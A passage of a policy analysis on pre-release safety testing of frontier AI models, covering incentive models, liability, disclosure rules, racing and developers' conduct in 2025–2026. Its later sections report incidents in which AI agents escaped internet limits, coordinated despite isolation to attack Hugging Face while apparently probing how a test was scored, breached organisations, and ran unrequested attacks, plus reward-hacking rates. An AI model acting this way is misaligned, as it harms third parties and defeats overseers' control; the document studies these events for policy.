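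Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause $10 billion of harm, and each week of delay costs $50 million. Releasing the model untested then carries $1 billion of expected harm.

| Whose costs count | Best testing time | Chance of finding the flaw | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that bears all the harm (s = 1) | 6.4 weeks | 80% | $200 million |
| Developer that bears half (s = 0.5) | 3.7 weeks | 60% | $400 million |
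| Developer that bears a fifth (s = 0.2) | None | 0% | $1 billion |
| Society, if half the delay cost is custom passing to rivals | 9.2 weeks | 90% | $100 million |

A developer that bears a fifth of the harm does no testing, because the first week would cost it $50 million and reduce its own expected loss by only about $44 million.

Even a developer that pays for all the harm its model causes stops testing almost three weeks earlier than would be best for society. When a customer tires of waiting and buys from a rival, the developer loses a sale but the rival gains one. If half the developer's cost of delay comes from sales lost to rivals, a week of delay costs society only $25 million. For liability alone to make the developer test for 9.2 weeks, the best length for society, the law would have to charge it twice the harm. This reason for punitive damages is separate from Weil's, which is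 based on catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.

### Reputation

Even without any law, customers can make a developer bear part of the harm it causes. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this as a game in which developers either follow safety precautions or ignore them. A developer that ignores them moves faster but risks being found out, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing.

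Suppose an incident that does $10 billion of harm would cost the developer $4 billion in lost business if people traced it to the developer's model, and there is an even chance that they would. The expected loss is $2 billion, a fifth of the harm, so reputation alone would not lead the developer to do any testing. If the harm were $100 billion, the developer might still have only $4 billion of business to lose, and it would still release the model untested. Reputation protects the public best when the harm is small compared with the developer's sales and someone can trace it. No one knows how often outsiders find out about careless testing, or how many customers then leave.

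Competition may also put more of this pressure on a developer's business customers than on the developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a provider of language models that sells to several competing firms. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the provider, which does the pre-release testing, may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work.

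### What testing and reporting duties add

If developers had to test for six weeks, they would find the flaw 78% of the time. For the developer that would otherwise do no testing, this requirement would cut expected harm by about $780 million. The delay would cost that developer $300 million, though the cost to society would be $150 million. The requirement would add 2.3 weeks of testing for the developer that bears half the harm, and none for the one that bears all of it.

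These results depend on how many flaws the tests find. If testers worked a third as fast (12 instead of 4 in the formula), six weeks would find only 39% of flaws. The duty would still be worthwhile for society in this example, because it would prevent about $390 million of harm at a cost of $150 million. It would not be worthwhile if six weeks of testing found fewer than 15% of flaws.

A developer that is reluctant to test has a reason to choose poor tests. The one that bears a fifth of the harm would save itself only $155 million by testing properly for six weeks, about half of what the delay costs it, so it would look for the cheapest way to comply with a testing rule. Lawmakers can specify the tests, but then developers may test only what the rule describes. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that US rules require bicycle makers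 to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A further difficulty with AI is that advanced systems might behave differently because of a test, and tests that ignore this are likely to become uninformative, according to *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025).

A reporting duty works by raising s, the developer's share of the harm, rather than by setting a minimum testing time. The share rises because customers, insurers and courts can respond to failures they know about. If reports raised it from 20% to 50%, the developer would test for 3.7 weeks instead of not at all. The share would have to reach about 90% for the developer to find as many flaws as it would under a six-week testing duty.

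An advantage of raising s over setting a fixed minimum is that testing time adjusts to the danger. If the chance of a flaw doubled to 20%, a developer that bore half the harm would test for 6.4 weeks instead of 3.7, without anyone changing a rule. The developer would also have a reason to look for faster tests.

### When finding a flaw costs the developer more than missing it

So far we have assumed that the developer fixes every flaw it finds. But some flaws are expensive to fix, and a developer that knows about a flaw and releases the model anyway is in a worse legal position than one that didn't know about it.

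Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a flaw would cause $10 billion of harm and that fixing it would take 40 weeks and cost $2 billion. If the developer releases the model without testing for the flaw, victims can prove little, and it expects to pay them $1 billion. If it releases the model and its own records show that it knew about the flaw, it expects to pay $5 billion. A developer that finds the flaw will therefore choose the $2 billion fix. Because that is $1 billion more than it would have expected to pay without testing, it would rather not run the test, even if the test were free and the fix would prevent $10 billion of harm.

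Lawmakers could remove this incentive through strict liability, which makes an unknown flaw as expensive for the developer as a known one. If the developer pays $5 billion either way, it saves $3 billion by finding and fixing the flaw. A safe harbour could also remove the incentive, by lowering the liability for a known flaw to that for an unknown one. The developer's records would then no longer increase its liability, but it would release the model with the flaw, because paying $1 billion is cheaper than the fix.

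American law already has some of the effects that strict liability would have. Courts admit a company's safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what it knew, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on responsibility for AI systems. The article also cites legal authority for treating sellers as if they knew what reasonable testing would have revealed. A developer therefore can't plead ignorance after skipping a test that every careful company runs. It can still do so after skipping an unusual test, and few tests of frontier models are well established. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that negligence law can still push developers towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security.

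Experimental evidence suggests that companies have some reason to fear that analyzing risks will count against them in court. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a case about a car accident. In some versions, the company had compared the costs and benefits of a safety improvement and decided not to make it. Even a sound analysis didn't protect the company from punitive damages, and according to Viscusi's summary, such analyses made these awards more frequent. Participants imposed larger penalties when the company's analysis had put a higher value on human life, using that figure as a starting point. The participants were judging companies that had studied a risk and left it in place, so the experiment doesn't show that jurors would punish a developer for finding a flaw and fixing it.

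Companies in other industries appear to have responded to this incentive. Trout and colleagues report evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury the findings of investigations into break-ins to avoid creating evidence of negligence. In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that company lawyers had screened and sometimes vetoed research into harms to children on its virtual-reality platforms in order to "establish plausible deniability", according to Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies*. According to a US Senate (2025) letter to Mark Zuckerberg, legal staff reportedly gave "regulatory concerns" as a reason for refusing studies, including a wish to avoid "actual knowledge" that children were using the platform. Meta denies the allegations.

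In a broader example from the chemical industry, manufacturers have done little or no toxicity testing on the vast majority of chemicals people encounter every day. The legal scholar Albert Lin calls this a rational response to markets, liability rules and regulation. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes liability rules that would make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning, as well as disclose what they know.

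None of these cases concerns pre-release tests of AI models. Developers of frontier models may also have more reason to test than a chemical company does, because they often need to understand a model's behaviour to make it useful. The incentive not to test is probably strongest for dangers that don't affect ordinary use, such as help with pathogens.

### How a reporting duty can reduce testing

A duty to publish test results can have a similar effect even if nobody sues. Polinsky and Shavell showed this for companies that can choose whether to learn how risky their products are.

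In another example with invented numbers, four developers have safe models and four have risky ones, but none of the eight knows which it has. A developer earns $400 million if customers know its model is safe and $100 million if they know it is risky. If customers think the two are equally likely, it earns $250 million.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and four of the developers test. Two get good results and publish them. The other two get bad results and say nothing, as do the four that never tested. Customers can't tell these six apart, but they can work out that only two of the six models are safe, so each silent developer earns $200 million. A developer that tests has an even chance of earning $400 million or $200 million, which averages $300 million. One that doesn't test earns $200 million, so testing is worth $100 million.

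If disclosure is mandatory, a developer that tests has an even chance of earning $400 million or $100 million, an average of $250 million. A developer that doesn't test also earns $250 million, because customers know it isn't hiding anything. Testing therefore has no financial value for the developer. In Polinsky and Shavell's full analysis, testing keeps some value because a company that knows its risk can set a better price, though less than it has under voluntary disclosure.

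Their result needs several conditions:

- The company can choose not to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate the search for information, it should simply require disclosure as well.
- The people at risk are the company's customers, who buy less when they learn of a risk.
- Customers can't tell whether a silent company has tested, but the government can find out and enforce the duty.
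- The company is either not liable for harm or liable only for negligence. Under strict liability customers expect full compensation, so disclosure doesn't affect their purchases and the two regimes are equivalent.

Mandatory disclosure may not leave the public worse off even if it leads companies to test less, because customers learn the bad news that companies would otherwise hide. Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall.

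For frontier models, Polinsky and Shavell's analysis could overstate or understate the harm the duty does by discouraging testing. Many dangerous failures would hurt people who aren't customers, so a bad result might reduce sales less than in the example, and the duty would discourage less testing. On the other hand, the companies in the analysis use what they learn to set prices, not to make the product safer. If a developer would have fixed the flaw, each skipped test does more damage than the analysis allows for.

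Biden's order required reporting but not testing, the combination that Polinsky and Shavell warn about. A law that requires both avoids most of the problem, though developers could still be reluctant to run tests beyond the minimum.

### Races between developers

Rivals can make delay more expensive. If competition doubled the weekly cost to $100 million, a developer that bore all the harm would test for 3.7 weeks instead of 6.4, the same as if the cost had stayed at $50 million and it bore only half the harm. A duty on every developer would remove much of that extra cost, though customers could still leave for a foreign developer that the duty doesn't cover.

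*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. The model also includes "enmity" between teams, where 0 means a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 means a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

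When nobody knows how able any team is, and ability ranges from 0 to μ, each of n teams with enmity e chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
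| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

A law that raises every team's safety avoids the disadvantage a team faces when it raises its safety alone. In the case of five hostile teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has a one-in-five chance of winning. A team that raised its safety to 0.8 alone would cut its chance of winning to about one in 500. If a law raised all five teams to 0.8, each would still have a one-in-five chance, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 20%.

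*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The game was highly simplified, but the results suggest that a developer in second or third place may be the first to cut testing.

The table also implies that reporting duties could be dangerous, since more knowledge of rivals raises the risk in every row. A leader that can see a close follower has to take more risks to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find instead that secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In their model, the danger grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety,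 and two firms can speed up or pause at any time, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once and can't react later. Frontier developers release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide here. It supports reporting on models that developers use internally, as well as on those they sell.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms may restrain themselves without government intervention. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, and when the risk is high, only restraint can. This result assumes that a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. A failure that killed many people but left the developers in business would give them much less reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if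 the firms also took account of society's losses. Liability is one way to make them do so.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which competition can push firms to deploy as fast as possible even when they expect to lose money by doing so. In the model, a large enough private liability prevents this. Such a liability would hardly deter a developer that couldn't pay it.

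*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines the speed of research rather than release. In Gan's analysis, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on the computing power each may devote to capability research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Requiring every developer to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety instead would reduce the chance only to about 54%. Gan finds that the White House Accord doesn't slow the race, because its audits leave developers with just as much to gain from speed.

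Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, then adjusted the strength of the contest until developers raced at that speed. The results therefore describe a scenario and aren't evidence that developers are racing. But they point to a limit of pre-release testing, which delays sales more than research.

### What each position has to assume

Nobody outside the developers knows most of the quantities in these calculations, and even the developers don't know all of them. The three positions on federal policy depend on different guesses about these quantities.

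| Unknown quantity | Fewer requirements | Binding duties | Liability in place of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from an untested model (q × H) | Small, or developers already prevent most of it | Large, at least for the most capable models | Large, and courts can measure it after the event |
| Share of harm that developers bear (s) | Already high, through customers and existing law | Low, and hard to raise enough | Low now, but courts or Congress can raise it close to 1 |
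| Cost of a week's delay (c) | High for society as well as for the developer | Mostly custom that passes to rivals | Developers can weigh it better than officials |
| How fast tests find flaws | Slowly, if officials choose the tests | Fast enough, if outsiders check the tests | Faster, if developers choose the tests |
| Extra cost of knowing about a flaw | Low while testing is voluntary | Matters less when developers have to look | Low, because ignorance is no defence |

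With the invented numbers, a six-week testing duty benefits society by a wide margin. But if the chance of a flaw were 1% instead of 10%, releasing the model untested would be best even for society. The same would be true if a week's delay cost society $250 million, or $1 billion a month. Some opponents of regulation think delay is very expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that "every month matters" because of competition with China, and also considers tort liability ill-suited to frontier development.

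Developers probably have a fair idea of what a week's delay costs them, though they have a reason to exaggerate it to lawmakers. They know less about how much of the harm they would have to pay for, which depends on lawsuits that courts haven't yet decided. The chance of a flaw is hardest to estimate, because each new model may fail in ways that earlier ones didn't.

Testing time is easier to observe, but it's ambiguous. Suppose a developer that used to test for 6.4 weeks now stops after about 3.7. If it expects to bear half as much of the harm as before, or if competition has doubled its cost of delay, its chance of finding the flaw has fallen from 80% to 60%. If its testers have instead become almost three times as fast, that chance has risen to 93%.

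## What developers did as federal requirements fell away

After January 2025, some developers published safety reports late or not at all, and the largest developers weakened their promises to pause. In 2026, two of them stopped training runs and kept finished models from the public, though no federal law required them to.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, less than three months after Trump revoked Biden's order, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days for the new o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said testing had become less thorough because OpenAI wanted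 to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. A current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, according to a source in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A team with one week to test would probably have missed them, unless its methods were much faster.

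OpenAI said its methods were faster because it had automated many tests. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In the system card it published for o3, OpenAI reported that its internal safety group had judged the model below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

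However, automation doesn't make up for tests that developers don't run. To learn how far someone could misuse a model, testers can retrain it on specialised data, such as biology texts, and measure how much more dangerous it becomes. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models.

The testers' account deserves weight, even though they spoke anonymously, because they knew the work firsthand. But it covers only one company in one spring. Without figures for how many flaws each test found, outsiders can't tell how much of the lost time OpenAI made up through automation.

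### Late and missing system cards

Three well-known models of 2025 reached users without a system card.

| Model | Release | What the developer published | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025, as a preview | A six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June | The full report follows general availability |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card; some safety scores later | It was "not a frontier model" |
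| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | A card dated 20 August | None when Fortune asked in July |

In 2023, Google promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on major new models, and it made a similar promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers called Google's delay in publishing such a report "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It later said that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had tested Gemini 2.5.

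Part of the dispute was about when a model counts as released. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that the company publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the family becomes generally available. Under that policy, people can use a "preview" for months before they see the full results. The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public has access to it.

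OpenAI said it didn't publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This was a fair reading of the 2023 promise, which covered only models more powerful than the existing state of the art. But less capable models can also have weak safeguards. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards through prompts. That was worse than both o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1 did much better on jailbreak prompts written by people, scoring 0.96.

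A company may test a model without publishing a report. In *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked whether xAI had done the tests properly.

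xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated six weeks after the release. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised the policy that xAI had published with its first card. To release a model, xAI required it to be dishonest less than half the time on one benchmark, which the critic thought had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Microsoft, which sells access to xAI's Grok 4 on its cloud service, ran its own tests and found the model more likely to produce harmful content than others it had evaluated and offered there. Microsoft warns customers of this on its *Grok 4* page. This gives some support to the idea that the market can check developers, though Microsoft still offered the model.

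Practice later improved at some companies. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 3 Pro dated 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, according to issue *AI #195* of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter.

### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic used to promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

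The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own. The index's outside reviewers accused the companies of "moving goalposts". They wanted Anthropic to restore its pledge and OpenAI to stop letting executives overrule its safety group. They couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' approval.

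These changes fit the race models, and supporters of binding duties can reasonably cite them as evidence that a company's unilateral promises don't last under competition. Biden's order had never required anyone to pause, so its repeal didn't free Anthropic from any legal duty to do so.

### Restricted releases, training pauses and a cancelled launch

Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners before the government asked developers, in the June 2026 order, to share models with it. The restriction is the clearest case that year of a developer giving up sales without a federal request.

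The pauses came in August. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped one kind of training, which prepares models for customers by rewarding them for good results. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic therefore paused some work briefly, even though it had dropped its promise to do so six months earlier.

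On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, including training and testing, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents earlier that summer in which OpenAI agents probed US government websites.

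These pauses followed failures that had already affected outsiders or escaped a developer's controls. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for voluntary pre-release testing. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved the release after internal tests found that it didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Opponents of regulation say developers will give up launches when tests find dangerous failures, as OpenAI did here.

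OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful by then, because its agents had attacked another company in July and investigators were paying attention. A developer with no recent scandal might have decided differently. The delay was also fairly short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

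By December OpenAI had announced that it would allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to Zvi's *AI #197*. Their value will depend on what they may examine and whether they can publish unfavorable findings. An evaluator who sees a model during training could catch problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Either company could still end the arrangement without breaking a federal rule.

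### Incidents during training and testing

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

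Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A law requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it would have given OpenAI until 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the company disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

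The table lists these cases alongside the other OpenAI incidents and the visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed. "By" before a date means that the company knew no later than that date and may have known earlier.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July, during a test | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
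| Anthropic models break into three organisations | During tests dating back to April | By 30 July | Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July |
| Anthropic agents file 20 visa applications | May to August, during tests | By mid-October | Press reports by mid-October |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | OpenAI's disclosure by 25 September |
| OpenAI agent gets around internet limits | 20 September, during training | By 25 September | OpenAI's report by 25 September |

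At least four of these five incidents happened during training or testing, so a rule that applies only when a developer releases a model would not have covered them. A testing requirement could even lead to more such incidents if it made companies run more tests with powerful agents but didn't require secure environments for those tests.

Developers also may not have told every victim promptly. In the visa case, Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force said officials "immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected and fix their systems, MeriTalk reported. Outside researchers linked OpenAI's agents to the attack that closed RubyGems to new users in May.

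These incidents are also a poor measure of whether developers became more careless. A model that can't hack won't break into a company during a test, however careless the tester. Some earlier incidents may have stayed private. Developers had more reason to search their records after the Hugging Face attack, so a rise in disclosures could partly reflect better searching.

### The British test of GPT-6 Astra

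AISI reported on 28 September that, in 29.2% of simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assigned task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra and switched off OpenAI's filters for blocking cyberattacks. The result therefore measures what the model would do in that simulation if those filters failed, which is useful to know because filters sometimes fail. It doesn't mean that Astra would attack someone in 29.2% of ordinary tasks.

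OpenAI had begun releasing Astra on 3 September. AISI may have told OpenAI about the result earlier, but the public learned of it 25 days after the first customers got access. A duty to publish serious results by the day of release could prevent that delay, but a duty to test wouldn't be enough on its own, since the test had already taken place.

### Transparency scores and safety grades

Two recurring indices compare developers over time. Neither measures how many dangerous failures a company finds.

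*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, with one point available for each of 100 indicators. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, and companies could then challenge the results. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025.

Much of that fall comes from changes to the index. Its researchers made several indicators harder, and of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. The researchers also added four low-scoring companies, without which the 2025 average would have been about 49.

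Companies became less cooperative. In 2024, 74% of those that researchers contacted agreed to prepare reports, but in 2025 only 30% did, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., Stanford CRFM, 2025). The index also documents cases in which a company stopped disclosing something it had previously made public.

The index covers much more than pre-release testing, including training data, energy use and customers. Wan and colleagues found that developers usually disclosed test results but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Overlap matters because a model can answer a question correctly by reproducing an answer from its training data.

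For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to judge safety practices more broadly. In summer 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack and the training pauses. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where a C is 2.0.

| Company | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Safety grade, winter 2025 | Safety grade and score, summer 2026 |
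|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | −14 | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | −6 (Google) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | −29 | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba | New in 2025, at 26 | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | New in 2025, at 14 | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | New in 2025, at 32 | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | −37 | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The reviewers' views affect these grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry and that four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral complained that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The results in each category are more useful than the overall grade. OpenAI's overall grade fell, for example, but it ranked first for risk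 assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with varied outside testers.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the poor grades of winter 2025 on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). The decline since then is weak evidence that US deregulation was responsible, because two of the four companies whose grades fell are Chinese, and Mistral, which had the largest fall in transparency, is French. Foreign companies might follow American practice, but a worldwide decline could equally have a cause other than US law.

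Newer measurements test the models directly. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker in late 2026 that included tests for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing its task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

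All three developers faced the same federal rules, so company choices must account for much of the difference. But one test isn't enough to rank the developers on safety, since other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

### Whether the repealed order would have changed the outcome

Biden's reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Wan and colleagues found that training computation is among the things companies disclose least, so outsiders often can't tell which models crossed that threshold. The table assumes that a model crossed it unless otherwise noted.

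| Episode | Would the repealed requirement have applied? | Would it plausibly have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter tests of o3 | Yes, to the results but not to the length of testing | Probably not, though thin results might have prompted questions |
| Late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, but the report would have gone to the government | Not for the public |
| No card for GPT-4.1 | Only if its training crossed the threshold | Not for the public |
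| Late card for Grok 4 | Yes, to results on the listed dangers | Officials could have seen test results that the public couldn't |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | No | No |
| Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, to Anthropic's own tests of their safeguards | Possibly, if earlier reports had led to a shared standard |
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos | Yes, to test results but not to access | No, since Anthropic limited access anyway |
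| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | No duty to pause | No, since both paused anyway |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, to test results but not to the release decision | No, since OpenAI shelved it anyway |
| OpenAI and Anthropic promise to admit evaluators | No | No |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Partly, through reports on hacking tests and training security | Doubtful, unless officials had noticed weak isolation |
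| Anthropic models break into organisations | Partly, for the same reasons | Doubtful |
| Anthropic agents file visa applications | Hardly, since the failure was a badly prepared test | Unlikely |
| OpenAI agents probe government websites | Partly | Doubtful |
| OpenAI agent gets around internet limits | Partly | Unlikely |
| AISI finds unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra | Yes, to OpenAI's own tests but not to AISI's | Officials might have known more before release but couldn't have blocked it |

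The order would have most affected the dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026. Officials and developers hadn't agreed on how serious a gap in a model's safeguards must be before the government steps in. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, a person familiar with the dispute said the government might have avoided the restrictions if there had been a shared scale for rating such gaps.

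That is plausible but speculative. Anthropic's report would not have included the gaps that Amazon's researchers found, and the government would still have had to turn many companies' reports into a common standard. The testing guidance that the order had asked NIST for would have been a reasonable place to start.

The order covered models still in training, so it applied earlier than a rule tied to release would have. But its security questions were about intruders, whereas in the Hugging Face attack OpenAI failed to contain its own agents. Commerce could later have added questions about containment, and a company that had to answer them might have checked its controls more carefully.

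Reports are also useful only if the office receiving them has the expertise to assess them, and CAISI might have had too little money to learn much from them. Axios put the office's operating budget at $15 million, somewhat above the Associated Press figure. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the office needed $84 million a year just to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan.

Trump's decision to revoke the order may have changed more than a comparison with the old order shows. If the order had survived, Commerce might have finished its rule on quarterly reports, and a later administration or Congress might have required testing. Developers that expected stricter rules might have kept better records before those rules arrived, though nobody can test how likely that was.

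### Why the record can't isolate deregulation

The effect of deregulation is hard to measure because every US developer above the threshold lost its federal duties on the same day, leaving no similar US developers that kept theirs for comparison. The order had also been in force for less than 15 months, so there is little evidence of how developers behaved under it. The average transparency score rose from 37 to 58 during that time, but largely because the researchers had begun asking companies for unpublished information.

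Models also became much more capable. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. In AISI's simulation, Astra carried out unrequested attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model faced a federal testing duty, so the repeal of January 2025 can't explain the increase, though capability, training methods or both could.

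Competition also pushed developers to release models faster. OpenAI's testers mentioned this pressure in 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 policy made a pause depend on its lead over competitors. Deregulation may have strengthened the pressure by removing prospective rules that would have applied to every US developer. These companies were already racing while Biden's order was in force, so deregulation didn't create the pressure.

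State law, by contrast, pushed developers to be more open. xAI (2025) updated its safety framework on 30 December 2025 and said it complied with California's new AI safety law. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If federal repeal made companies less open while state law made them more open, a count of published frameworks would show only the net effect.

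The federal government also kept pressing companies without imposing written requirements. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because US officials had asked for time to assess it. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the later release. But after the restrictions on Anthropic in June, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request almost as an order.

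## Whether courts and existing agencies make developers pay for harm

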